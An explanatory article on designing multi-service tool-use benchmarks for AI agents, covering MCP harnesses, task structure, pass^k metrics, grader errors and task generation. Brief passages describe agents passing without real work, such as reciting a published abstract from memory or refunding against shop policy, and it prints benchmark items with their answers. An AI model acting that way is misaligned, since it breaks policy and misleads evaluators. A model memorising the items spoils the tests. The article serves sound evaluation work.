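# Building realistic tool-use benchmarks for AI agents that need several external services

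## What is a multi-service tool-use benchmark made of?

A multi-service tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks that test whether an AI system can complete work that requires more than one external service, such as a code host together with a notes database, a mail server or a search engine. The system receives a written request and a list of functions it may call. Software runs the system, records its actions, and compares the outcome with what a correct run should produce. Most recent benchmarks of this kind use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 to let models find and call the functions of many services in a common format.

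An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. A *tool* is a single function that the agent can call, with a name, a description and typed arguments. A *server* is a program that offers the tools of one service, such as GitHub or Notion. The *harness* is the software that runs the agent, connects it to the servers, enforces limits and records the run.

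### How a tool call travels

Suppose a user wants a research paper and the agent has a tool for searching the preprint archive arXiv. The model can only produce text, so it cannot reach arXiv itself. The architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) divides the remaining work among a host (the application that contains the model), one client for each connection, and the servers. In a benchmark, the harness takes the place of the host. Before the agent starts, each client sends its server a `tools/list` request. The server returns an entry for every tool with its name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and an input schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the arguments, their types and which are required. The harness merges these entries into one list and gives it to the model with the user's request.

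The model then writes a tool call, such as `arxiv_search_papers` with a query string as its argument. The harness intercepts this text, finds the server that provides the tool, and sends that server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server queries the service behind it and returns the result, which the harness appends to the conversation. The model reads the result and either writes another call or gives its final answer.

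A server is separate from the service behind it. The arXiv server, for example, can run on the tester's own machine while the archive it queries is on the open internet. A benchmark described as using real servers may therefore still use live, copied or invented data. In the version of the protocol that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July 2026, each request is independent and the protocol keeps no session. Anything that must persist between calls is kept in the service's data or in an identifier that the model copies from one result into its next call.

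The harness also affects the score. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that starts only the servers named in a task, rejects calls whose arguments break the tool's schema, and restarts the servers' containers (isolated packages of software) for each run so that nothing carries over. The harness of the *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) likewise starts a new server container for every experimental condition. The Toolathlon harness, described in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), handles tool errors and overlong results, and stops any run after 100 turns.

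Such settings can change after publication. In April 2026 Scale AI, the company behind MCP-Atlas, replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls, added retries for temporary tool errors, and upgraded the model that judges the answers. The listed pass rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 62.3% to 69.8%. Scale AI made the three changes together, and the later entry also specifies high reasoning effort, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the harness. Still, the original setup may have caused some failures that had looked like limits of the model.

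### The parts of a task

Bandi and colleagues define a task as a tuple of five parts: goal, context, allowed tool set, reference trajectory and claims list. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had already included the first three, but it uses a separate function to test for success. The goal is the outcome the user wants, and the context is its background and constraints. The agent receives both in a single message in ordinary language. The allowed tool set lists the tools that the harness lets the agent see and call during the task. The reference trajectory is a recorded sequence of tool calls that solves the task, and the claims list breaks the correct answer into separate facts.

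In one task that the MCP-Atlas team prints in full, a user is researching how effective advertisements are and comparing the literature with "our own online database advertising data". The user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on how well ad controls work. The user also asks which of their own campaigns that started between 2015 and 2023 had the highest engagement rate, what date it started, and what its locality was. The message doesn't name arXiv or Notion, the notes-and-database application that holds the campaign records.

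The agent can call 15 tools on this task, and the reference solution uses three of them: the arXiv search, the Notion search and the Notion database query. The other 12 are *distractors*, meaning tools that the reference solution doesn't use. Three of these also belong to Notion (they retrieve a database, a page or a block), four read or search the messaging service Slack, two read a "memory" server that stores a graph of facts, two look up the registration of internet domains, and one fetches web pages. The team's own guideline is 5 to 10 distractors, so this task exceeds it. An agent can use a distractor without making a mistake, for example by fetching the abstract from arXiv's website with the page fetcher.

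The reference trajectory has three steps:

1. Search arXiv for "jane castleman ad locality 2024", which returns the abstract.
2. Search Notion for "advertising", which turns up the relevant database.
3. Query that database by its identifier, which returns the campaign data.

Step 3 depends on the identifier that step 2 returns, while the arXiv search could come at any point. The list omits some of the work. The agent still has to find the highest engagement rate among the campaigns in the date range, either by sorting the query or by reading through the results.

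There are five claims. The first is that a 2024 paper by Castleman is titled *Why am I Still Seeing This*, and the second is the text of its abstract. The third is that three campaigns tie at an engagement rate of 15%. The fourth is their starting dates, 24 June 2022, 20 September 2019 and 9 September 2017, and the fifth is their localities, which in the same order are national, international and international. The user asked about one campaign but the database contains three winners, so a complete answer must also correct the question.

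In one published run, the model GLM 4.5 found the paper but then searched for the campaigns on the memory server, even though the Notion tools were in its list throughout. It found records about a construction company there and reported to the user that the advertising data was missing.

According to Scale AI, the agent receives the user's message and the tools, but no extra instructions on how to behave. The judge, a language model, scores one claim at a time. It receives the claim, guidance on how to score it, the user's message and the agent's final answer.

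| Part | In the Castleman task | Does the agent see it? | Does the judge see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and context | The user's message | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed tool set | 15 tools | Yes | No |
| Reference trajectory | 3 calls | No | No |
| Claims list | 5 facts | No | Yes, one at a time |
| The agent's own tool calls | Varies by run | Yes | No |
| The agent's final answer | Varies by run | Yes | Yes |

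The reference trajectory therefore doesn't affect whether an agent passes. Bandi and colleagues use it to diagnose where a failed run went wrong. The last "No" in the judge's column matters more, because it means that passing doesn't depend on whether the agent called any tools.

The tuple leaves out the *initial state*, the data that the services hold when the task begins, although Scale AI does seed its databases and documents with fixed contents. The Castleman task, for example, needs a Notion database already filled with campaigns. Toolathlon includes the initial state as part of the task, and 72 of its 108 tasks come with a script or a folder of files that sets up this data, such as a course website with dozens of students. Toolathlon also has no claims list. Many of its tasks ask the agent to change something, so a script inspects what the agent left in the services, which is called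 a *state check*.

### Counting successes

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Benchmarks therefore often run each task several times, and there are three common ways to summarize the results. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks the agent solves in a single attempt, usually averaged over several attempts. *Pass@k* is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. *Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the share it solves in all k attempts.

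In a hypothetical run, an agent attempts each of four tasks three times. It succeeds three times on the first, twice on the second, once on the third and never on the fourth. Its pass@1 is 50%, because 6 of the 12 attempts succeed. Its pass@3 is 75%, because three of the four tasks have at least one success. Its pass^3 is 25%, because it succeeds on all three attempts for only one task.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and a way to estimate it when the number of attempts n is larger than k. If c of the n attempts succeed, the task scores C(c, k) / C(n, k) on pass^k and 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) on pass@k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The second task above, with two successes in three attempts, has three possible pairs of attempts. One pair consists of two successes, so the task scores 1/3 on pass^2. Every pair contains at least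 one success, so it scores 1 on pass@2. The benchmark's score on each metric is the average over tasks.

Pass@k is reasonable when a programmer can test ten candidate solutions and keep the one that works. But a customer who asks an airline's agent to change a flight gets one attempt, and the airline needs that attempt to succeed for every customer, so pass^k is more relevant. The two figures can differ widely. On Toolathlon, Li and colleagues report a pass@1 of 38.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pass@3 of 51.9% and a pass^3 of 20.4%. The model solved 56 of the 108 tasks at least once in three attempts and 22 every time, which leaves 34 that it could solve but not reliably.

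Pass^k also gives some indication of how failures are spread across tasks. In the retail half of τ-bench, GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks in one attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have solved only about 2% of them all eight times. So its chance of success must have varied between tasks, and on some it must have been well above 61%.

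### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A benchmark score is only as good as the match between the passes it records and the tasks the agent actually completed. A *false failure* is a run scored as failed because of a fault in the task, environment, harness or grader. A *false pass* is a run scored as passed although the agent did not do what the task's author meant to require.

Both could happen with the Castleman request. If Notion rejected the query because too many runs were using it at once, an honest agent would report that it could not read the campaign data and would fail through no fault of its own. A false pass could happen because the abstract has been public since August 2024. A newer model might recite it from its training data without searching, and the judge, which sees only the answer, could not tell. The campaign records were a safeguard, because three of the five claims rest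 on a private database. But Scale AI publishes all five claims on a public web page, so a model trained on that page could know those three as well.

Both errors occur in practice. Li and colleagues found that many open-source MCP servers had bugs or lacked tools that their tasks needed, and they repaired or extended them before testing any model. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) checked each of 750 tasks by scoring the run from which it was derived. That run should pass, but for 104 tasks it did not. Those tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the rest to be failed by every model, and removing them raised every model's pass^3 by about six points without changing the ranking. Some failures on the 104 tasks were presumably real, but the benchmark had made all the models look weaker than they were.

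A grader can also pass an agent that should fail, and Yao and colleagues describe such a case in their own benchmark, τ-bench. Its grader checks the final state of a shop's database and a few required facts in the agent's messages. An agent that breaks the shop's policy by issuing a refund without first asking the customer to confirm can still pass.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A grader that accepts more routes and looser wording will fail fewer good runs but pass more bad ones. The two errors push the average score in opposite directions, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that either is rare. Their effect also depends on the metric. If random environment faults spoil 5% of attempts, an agent that would otherwise never fail scores 95% on pass@1 but about 86% on pass^3, because pass^3 requires all three attempts to succeed. Pass@k has the opposite weakness,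 because a single false pass among the k attempts is enough for the task to count as solved.

### From ToolBench to the MCP benchmarks

Early tool-use benchmarks covered a broad range of tools. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench from 16,464 programming interfaces (APIs) on the online marketplace RapidAPI, and had ChatGPT write the requests and search for solutions. They concluded that they could not fix one correct path for each test request, because the APIs changed over time and a request could have endlessly many valid solutions. Instead, they had ChatGPT judge success, and it agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on whether a run had passed. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tested more narrowly whether a model writes a correct call to the right function. Kamiński and colleagues describe its method as a check on the structure of the call, which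 a program can carry out without a judge. The leaderboard's third version added 800 multi-turn tasks.

The next generation of benchmarks simulated services instead of using real ones, to gain more control. τ-bench simulates a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one state that a correct agent should leave. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), its successor, τ²-bench, also lets the customer call tools in its telecom tasks. AppWorld came closer to multi-service work. *ProST* (2025), which uses it for training, describes nine simulated everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, filled with the records of about 100 invented users. AppWorld's tasks use 1.8 apps on average.

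Before MCP, every new data source needed its own connection, a problem Anthropic set out to solve with the protocol (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Benchmark designers could then use servers that other people had already written, and within a year many benchmarks did. Luo and colleagues wrote the tasks of MCP-Universe by hand and checked the results with programs. In *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model, o4-mini, to generate the tasks and grade much of the outcome. LiveMCPBench, LiveMCP-101, MCPMark and Toolathlon also date from 2025.

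The 2026 benchmarks are more varied. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 human-written tasks, all of which only read data. DynamicMCPBench is a procedure for generating new tasks from whatever servers the user has, and its published task set is one example of the output. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates personal applications such as email and social media, and *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) runs agents against successive versions of 123 servers to see how changes to the tools affect them.

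| Benchmark | Servers or apps | Tools | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 2 simulated businesses | 28 | 165 |
| AppWorld | 9 simulated apps | 457 | 750 |
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 104 |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 |
| LiveMCP-101 | 41 | not listed | 101 |
| MCPMark | 5 | about 50 | 127 |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 |
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 |
| DynamicMCPBench | 121 | 1,168 | 1,845 (750 used to compare models) |

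Most of these figures come from each benchmark's own paper, but those for LiveMCPBench and MCPMark come from a comparison by Bandi and colleagues, those for LiveMCP-101 from one by Li and colleagues, and AppWorld's from *ProST*. Published comparisons contradict each other. Li and colleagues credit MCP-Atlas with more than 40 servers, while its own paper reports 36. They also list 19 applications for an older benchmark, MCPEval. Bandi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both give it 5 servers and 19 tools, so the 19 is probably a tool count entered in the wrong column. The same mistake seems to have been made with MCP-RADAR, which has 42 servers according to Bandi and colleagues, 42 tools according to Wang and colleagues, and 6 applications according to Li and colleagues. The figures for ToolBench differ only in terminology. The 3,451 "tools" that some tables list are bundles of its 16,464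 APIs, each of which would count as a tool in other benchmarks.

A benchmark can also include many servers while most of its tasks use only one. Of the 104 tasks in MCP-Bench, 56 use a single server. In DynamicMCPBench, 29% of tasks use more than one, and Li and colleagues put the share in MCP-Universe at 10%. MCP-Atlas, by contrast, requires each task to need tools from at least two servers.

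## How are tasks written so that one service is not enough?

A task needs a second service when the result of a call to one service is an input to a later call to another, or decides what that later call should be. Such a link is a *dependency* between services. A task can use two services without a dependency if its message contains two separate questions or if both services do the same job.

### Linking one service to another

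One task in the public half of MCP-Atlas concerns AssaultCube, an open-source shooting game. The user wants to know the number of years between the creation of the game's code repository and the registration of its official site's domain. The agent's tools include a GitHub search and a WHOIS lookup, which returns a domain's registration record. The task has three claims: the repository was created in 2013, the domain was registered in 2006, and the difference is 7 years.

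An agent needs both services to do the subtraction, because GitHub holds no domain records and WHOIS holds no repositories. The WHOIS tool takes a domain name, which the user's message doesn't contain, so the agent first has to find the site's address, for instance on the repository's page. An agent that remembers the address from its training can skip that step and make the two lookups in either order, but it still needs both services.

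Another public task has a stricter chain, in which each answer is part of the next query. The user asks which product type led the company's sales data in the month when SpaceX first launched a car into space, and then which vehicle of that type sold best worldwide that year. A web search gives February 2018. The agent needs this date to query the company's cloud database, where the leading type is "Electric", and it needs both results to search for the best-selling electric vehicle of 2018. To make the database query depend on a web search, the author replaced a plain date with a riddle, but hardly anyone would pick out a month of sales data this way.

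In the task about Jane Castleman's paper on ad controls, however, the arXiv search and the Notion steps don't use each other's results, so the user could have sent two messages and received the same answers.

A joined task like this still tests whether an agent can choose the right tools for each half and remember to do both. GLM 4.5 failed because it looked for the campaigns in the wrong place. But the task doesn't test whether an agent can carry a result from one service to another. If an agent solves each half 80% of the time and the halves are independent, it will solve the joined task 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which a designer could predict from two single-service tasks. Joining can also let an agent skip a service. Bandi and colleagues pass an answer that satisfies at least 75% of the claims, so if four out of five claims came from one service, an agent could pass without using the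 other. The Castleman task avoids this because its claims are split more evenly.

In a hypothetical rewrite, the user asks for the campaigns that were running when the paper appeared, so the agent needs the paper's date to filter the database.

Ordinary work often contains such links already. In one Toolathlon task that Li and colleagues reproduce, the user asks the agent to grade a homework assignment that students emailed as Python files. The agent downloads the attachments, runs each file in a terminal, and enters a grade in Canvas, a course-management system. A correct file gets 10 and an incorrect one gets 0. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. The emails supply the files, the terminal results determine the grades, and a separate list matches students with their Canvas IDs. The agent needs all three to enter the correct grades, and the task's writer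 didn't have to invent a puzzle to connect them.

### Tasks written by people

The MCP-Atlas team first let task writers choose servers freely. When some servers turned out to be rare in the submitted tasks, the team started assigning target servers from the underrepresented categories. Each writer then had to write a request that naturally called for at least one of the assigned servers. The template for requests was "Achieve [complex goal] by synthesizing information from available resources", which doesn't hint at a particular tool. The template for claims required separate facts that come only from the expected tool outputs.

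Each task then had to meet a five-point checklist:

1. The correct answer doesn't change over time.
2. The request names no server or tool.
3. A model can't solve the task from memory alone.
4. There is only one correct final answer.
5. The task needs several tool calls, with a target of three to six, and ideally crosses servers or contains a condition.

Domain experts checked the drafts for correctness and solvability, and a second group of reviewers checked that the wording was natural. A language model compared the claims with the recorded tool outputs. People then reviewed a random sample again.

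These rules make dependency likely but don't guarantee it. The task format requires the necessary tools to come from at least two servers, but the checklist qualifies this with "ideally", and Bandi and colleagues write in several places that "the vast majority" of tasks need more than one. They also told task writers to prefer requests in which early results guide later calls, but the Castleman task entered the benchmark without any such link between its services.

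About a third of the tasks in MCP-Atlas contain a condition, meaning the result of one call determines which tool to call next. The paper's example is an agent that turns to a second search engine when the first finds too little. Such a task uses two servers, but a better search engine would make the second unnecessary. MCP-Atlas has at least four web search servers, so such overlap is easy to produce.

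The checklist also has no item on whether anyone would want the answer. In one public task, the agent has to work out the walk between a brunch and a museum visit on the user's calendar. The dependency is natural, because the agent needs the calendar to know the places, but the listed answer of 11 hours and 27 minutes is too long to be a realistic walk between the two.

Assigning servers only partly evened out how often each one is needed. Oxylabs, a web-scraping service, is needed in 155 tasks, the medical database PubMed in 30, and Context7, which provides software documentation, in 4. The counts for all 36 servers add up to 2,548. Bandi and colleagues say in one place that these counts cover 500 tasks and in another that they cover 1,000. Only 1,000 is plausible, because it gives an average of about 2.5 servers per task, whereas 500 would give about five, which is too many for tasks of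 three to six calls.

Li and colleagues also collected tasks in two rounds, but they started from what users want done. The team, made up of researchers and senior undergraduates in computer science, took tasks from real websites or wrote them to match real needs. In the first round, they could use any server from a list covering more than 50 applications. In the second, they searched for tasks that needed important applications that were still rare in the collection. After several weeks of filtering and revision, they had 108 tasks on 32 applications.

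Writing the request is a small part of the work in Toolathlon. Someone also has to prepare the initial state and write the scripts that reset it and check the result, which took a computer science graduate student 4 to 6 hours per task. Five or six experienced authors then reviewed and revised the tasks. Each round of checking took about 5 hours per task, and the team checked the whole benchmark once more before the final experiments.

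*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, takes its situations from 10,456,576 anonymised requests that users made to AI assistants and agreed to share for research. An embedding model converted each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings got similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped them. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol then read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest groups and judged whether the group was coherent. It wrote a description of a typical situation for each of the 233 groups that passed.

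People built the tasks from these descriptions in six steps:

1. A developer created a realistic workspace with files and simulated applications.
2. An automatic grader checked whether the workspace was realistic.
3. Two annotators accepted or rejected it.
4. The developer wrote the full task.
5. An automatic review assessed difficulty and fairness, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.
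6. Two senior reviewers judged the result independently, and the task survived only if both accepted it.

If reviewers rejected a task more than three times, it was permanently excluded. This rule was meant to stop developers from adjusting a weak task until it passed review.

The ShellBench tasks are modeled on real requests but don't include any. The team can't release the original records for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check how closely the tasks resemble them. The team asked users not to disclose private information, which probably makes requests about health or money rarer in the records than in real use. The team also lost uncommon requests by keeping only the largest groups.

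Conflicting records are another way to make a second source necessary. In one ShellBench task, the user wants a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening. An agent that reads only the listing could recommend a place that is closed to the group. This conflict was not hard to resolve, since 828 of 846 attempts chose the right venue. The task also may not have strictly required several services, because ShellBench stores many emails, calendars and web pages as files in one workspace, where an agent can sometimes read them all with the same tool. Koc (2026) reports in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that most of the tasks contain a complication such as outdated or contradictory information.

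### Tasks generated from a list of tools

Automatic generation often starts from the tools rather than from a user's need. In ToolLLM, for example, Qin and colleagues sampled groups of APIs and then had ChatGPT write requests to fit them.

Working backward in this way can create false requirements. Suppose a generator picks a calendar, a weather service and a currency converter, and a model writes a matching request in which the user is flying to Tokyo on Friday and wants to know the weather there and the value of 500 dollars in yen. The calendar is listed as required, but the user has already given the day. A grader that requires a call to every listed tool will fail an agent that answers both questions correctly without the calendar. It will also fail an agent that finds the exchange rate through a web search instead of the converter. Nobody can work out the original list from the request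 alone, and Kamiński and colleagues argue that such lists end up including tools the task doesn't require.

A plan that nobody has run may also be impossible to carry out, for example because the weather service has no forecast for that day. Kamiński and colleagues note that Qin and colleagues themselves found flaws in a large share of ToolLLM's generated requests and solutions. Wang and colleagues add that developers designed these APIs for separate purposes, so the output of one rarely fits the input of another. Tasks that combine them tend to be short or artificial.

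MCP-Bench was an attempt to keep the automation and fix the poor fit. Wang and colleagues chose servers whose tools complement each other and had o4-mini look for dependency chains, which are sequences in which each tool's output can serve as input to the next. Some chains follow from the tools themselves, and others make sense only in a particular scenario. When a task involved several servers, the team emphasized chains that crossed servers. The model then wrote a task around each chain. An automatic filter scored the tasks from 0 to 10 and removed any that scored below 9 for solvability or below 5 for practical use. The model rewrote the remaining tasks in vaguer language, and people checked whether they were realistic and whether an agent could carry them out.

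The printed examples vary in how well they make several services necessary. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the user wants a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, with the candidate parks narrowed to the three nearest by driving time and a weather forecast for each day. This task has real dependencies across three servers, because Google Maps needs the park locations from the National Parks server to calculate driving times, and those times determine which forecasts the agent should request from the weather server.

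Another example is a task about melanoma patients who become resistant to treatment. It counts as a two-server task because it uses BioMCP, a biomedical server, and Paper Search. Both servers are useful here, but both can search the medical literature, so an agent may be able to find the papers with BioMCP alone.

MCP-Bench gives its judge the dependency analysis used to create the task, and one of the judge's scores is for the agent's awareness of dependencies. A mistaken link in that analysis could therefore lower an agent's score, though by less than if the benchmark automatically failed agents for leaving out a tool on a fixed list.

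*MCP-Persona* combines both approaches. Its pipeline samples chains of tools under rules that require later tools to need the earlier outputs, not just be able to accept them. People discard chains that no realistic user would need. A language model drafts the request, and annotators then repair it, check that it agrees with the data and the tool chain, and delete any detail that the agent could look up. In one task, the user wants a colleague called Zhao to host a meeting, but the calendar tool accepts only an internal user ID. The agent has to use Zhao's phone number to look up the ID before it can create the event. Deleting such a detail is an easy way to create a dependency, and it often makes the request more natural, because people rarely know each other's internal IDs.

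### Tasks generated from a successful run

Kamiński and colleagues reverse the order in DynamicMCPBench. Their pipeline first records a run that works and then writes the task from it:

1. A program picks a small group of tools as a starting point. In some groups one tool's output fits another's input, and in others the tools have the same name on different servers.
2. A language model reads the descriptions of these tools and proposes a realistic goal. Its instructions forbid it to invent files or identifiers, and they call for "genuine data dependencies" in any goal that crosses servers.
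3. An agent called the explorer pursues the goal on the live servers, with a limit of 12 turns.
4. If the explorer succeeds, a model called the distiller turns the run into a task. It writes a request and a list of *effect checkpoints*, which are changes or values that any correct run must produce, whichever tools produced them.
5. A program scores the explorer's run against the new task and discards the task if its own run fails.

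The explorer and the distiller come from different model families. In principle, every task is based on a run that reached its goal, so the pipeline avoids plans that only look feasible. However, some tasks predate the last check and were added to the benchmark with requirements that their own runs don't meet.

The pipeline removes about a quarter of the tasks it produces. In their main description, Kamiński and colleagues attribute this to the comparison with the task's own run. But in a detailed count of their largest generation run, they attribute most rejections to a separate quality check, which looked for defects such as a mismatch between the request and the checkpoints. In that run, 980 goals led to 1,014 recorded runs (including retries) and 959 readable tasks, of which 710 (74%) passed the check. In an earlier pass, the rate was only 46% because an overloaded model provider returned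 empty replies, which the pipeline counted as rejections. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the generator writes tasks.

Working forward doesn't remove false requirements completely. In the team's worked example, the user asks the agent to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and lists the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The explorer also retrieved annual balance sheets and annual income statements, and the distiller turned both into checkpoints. An agent that supplied only what the user listed would miss two required effects. A broad reading of "financial health" could justify requiring balance sheets and income statements, but not requiring annual ones. False requirements like these come from the explorer's habits, whereas in ToolLLM they would have come from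 the designer's list.

Kamiński and colleagues tested how common this is by checking 100 tasks by hand. Of the 264 tool-related checkpoints, 261 matched a successful call in the original run, and the team judged all 261 necessary. This is much better than one would expect from an imposed tool list. But the team audited its own pipeline without blinding, and the stock example suggests that a sympathetic reader can find a reason for almost any step.

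The method also excludes any goal that no explorer can reach within 12 turns, whereas a human author can write a task that is beyond every current model. The pipeline still produces hard tasks, partly because one success by an explorer doesn't mean an agent can succeed every time.

### Cost, scale and coverage

Toolathlon gives the clearest picture of how long it takes people to write tasks. Its 108 tasks took 4 to 6 hours each to implement, or about 430 to 650 hours in total, and each round of checking added about 540 hours. Even with one round, that is between half and two-thirds of a year of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent finding the tasks.

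Bandi and colleagues argue that this effort keeps benchmarks with hand-written tasks and custom checking scripts below 250 tasks. They reached 1,000 hand-written tasks by replacing the scripts with lists of claims, which are quicker to write. Because the tasks only read data, task writers also didn't have to write a reset script or inspect the services afterwards.

Kamiński and colleagues generated 1,845 tasks automatically, and a company can run the same pipeline on its own servers. The strongest argument for automatic generation is that it can cover a company's internal tools, which will never appear in a public benchmark.

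But scale has not produced many tasks that need more than one service. Such tasks make up 46% of MCP-Bench and only 29% of DynamicMCPBench, where many of the 15 task categories test something else, such as choosing between tools with similar descriptions. Writing tasks by hand doesn't guarantee a high share either. Li and colleagues count 10% in MCP-Universe, which is hand-written. Designers get these tasks when they ask for them, as in MCP-Atlas, which has a two-server rule, and Toolathlon, whose designers looked for work that involves several applications.

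These shares are all based on how many servers a task uses, so they are upper limits on the share of tasks with a real dependency between services. The Castleman and melanoma tasks both count as multi-server tasks. A stricter test would remove each server in turn and treat it as optional if a capable agent can still finish the task. If the agent can't finish, the designer would still have to check the calls to see whether any result had to pass from one server to another, because a task that only combines independent requests would also fail without either service.

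### Do models do better on tasks from their own family?

Every author favours some tasks over others. Toolathlon was written entirely by people who work or study in computer science, which may influence which jobs they recognise as realistic. When a language model writes the tasks, related models may also find them easier, for example because they interpret a vague request the same way.

To limit any advantage models might have on tasks written by their own family, Kamiński and colleagues spread the authorship over many model families, none of which wrote more than 18% of the tasks. They then compared each model's pass^3 on tasks from its own family with its pass^3 on all the others. Across the 17 models whose families had written tasks, the average advantage on own-family tasks was 0.5 points and the median was −0.2.

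The average hides large differences in both directions. The number of tasks in the table below follows from the published percentages and is approximate.

| Model | Tasks by its own family | Score on these | Score on the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5.1 | 114 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 46 | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| minimax-m3 | 25 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 30 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |

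With about 114 tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as glm-5.1's. The negative gaps come from far fewer tasks, so they are less certain. An average near zero doesn't show that authorship is harmless, because a large advantage for one model can cancel a large disadvantage for another.

The comparison also mixes two possible causes. Perhaps glm-5.1 benefits from tasks that its relatives wrote, or perhaps those tasks are simply easier for everyone. To separate the two, one would subtract the gap that other models show on the same tasks:

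own-family advantage = (the model's score on its family's tasks − its score on the rest) − (other models' average score on those same tasks − their average score on the rest)

If other models also scored 20 points higher on the tasks from glm-5.1's family, only 5.5 of the 25.5 points would be an advantage. Kamiński and colleagues have released the result of every run, so anyone can calculate this.

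As a simpler safeguard, they recalculated the ranking after removing each model's own-family tasks. The order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order. Three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. The most notable change was that glm-5.1 fell from second place to third, with its score dropping from 50.3% to 46.4%.

This safeguard works only if models from several families wrote the tasks. In MCP-Bench, o4-mini wrote all of them and was also the default judge. In the results that Wang and colleagues published in August 2025, the three highest scores belong to gpt-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, which all come from OpenAI, like o4-mini. These may have been the best models in the test, but removing the tasks written by their own family would leave none, so the data can't rule out that they had an advantage.

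## How vague can a request be and still be fair?

People leave things out when they ask for help. They write "update my personal page" and expect the assistant to know which page they mean and what has changed. But a grader has to compare the agent's work with a correct outcome. If a request allows several outcomes and the grader accepts only one, an agent that chooses another reasonable reading fails. A benchmark author can prevent this by spelling out every detail in the request, but then the agent no longer has to work out what the user wants, which is a large part of the job in practice.

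### Three kinds of missing detail

Suppose a user writes, "Book the usual room for Thursday and let the auditors know." The agent can find the usual room by looking at past bookings in the calendar. Only the user knows how long Thursday's meeting will last, so the agent has to ask. Nobody has worded the message to the auditors yet, and the user probably doesn't care how it's worded.

| Missing detail | What can settle it | Fair treatment |
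|---|---|---|
| The usual room | Past bookings in the calendar | Require the right room |
| The length of the meeting | Only the user | Let the agent ask, or put the length in the request |
| The wording of the message | Nothing, because nobody has decided it | Accept any sensible wording |

The right way to handle a vague request depends on the data as well as the request. If the calendar were empty, the agent would have to ask about the room too. If past bookings were split evenly between two rooms, a grader that accepted only one of them would be arbitrary.

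### Toolathlon's rule: the services must settle it

Li and colleagues allow short, seemingly ambiguous requests in Toolathlon, as long as the agent can infer the user's intent from the state of the services, such as existing records or a document template. They want the data to support only one reading, which a script can check for.

In the main example, the user asks the agent to update the candidate information on a Notion page called HR Record, using the resumes in a folder, and to email a rejection to anyone who applied for a position that isn't currently open. The user doesn't describe the format of the entries or say where open positions are listed. However, the page has a database of candidates, with sample entries that show the format, and a database of job positions, with the number of vacancies for each.

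In a published run, Claude Sonnet 4 completed this task in 45 tool calls. It read both databases and the ten resumes, deleted the sample entries as the user had asked, and added the ten candidates. Three had applied to be securities traders and one to be a portfolio manager. Neither position had any vacancies, so the agent sent four rejections.

The sample entries show the agent what format to use. Alice Jackson's resume lists degrees from two universities, but the agent had only one column for her school. It entered Columbia Business School, where she earned her master's degree. Someone who had never seen a completed entry might have listed both. An agent that deletes the samples before reading them loses its best guide to the format.

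In the same task, the user supplies the exact text of the rejection, including the line breaks, but no subject line. The agent wrote "Application Status Update - Securities Trader Position" and passed, so the checking script evidently doesn't require a specific subject.

Other tasks vary in how much they leave to the agent's judgement. In one, the agent audits the security of a computer cluster and enters the results in a sheet called Week3, using the Week1 and Week2 sheets as a guide to the format. In another, the agent reads emails about accepted papers and updates the user's personal page on GitHub. It has to find the right repository and decide which files to change. The existing files may not make clear where to list a new paper, which could plausibly go in a news list, a publication list or both.

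The rule is hardest to apply when the data only implies the answer. In one machine-learning task, the user wants the agent to find the best of ten saved versions of a model, publish that version's folder on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and complete the README with test results. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the right version but failed because it didn't upload the images that the README displays. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the request doesn't mention images but argue that the agent should have inferred from the README that they were needed.

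The user asked for the best model's folder, which contained only two files, neither an image, so an agent could follow the request exactly and still fail. A careful person who opened the published page would probably notice the missing images and add them. Whether this counts as a false failure depends on how much initiative the user can reasonably expect.

Li and colleagues also add hints when they think a request leaves out too much. In one task the agent has to update dataset pages on Hugging Face, but the Hugging Face server has no tool for this, so they say in the request which file contains the access token. The agent can then make the change with its own code. DeepSeek-V3.1 worked out the correct licence information but never used the token this way, and failed.

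### Spelling everything out
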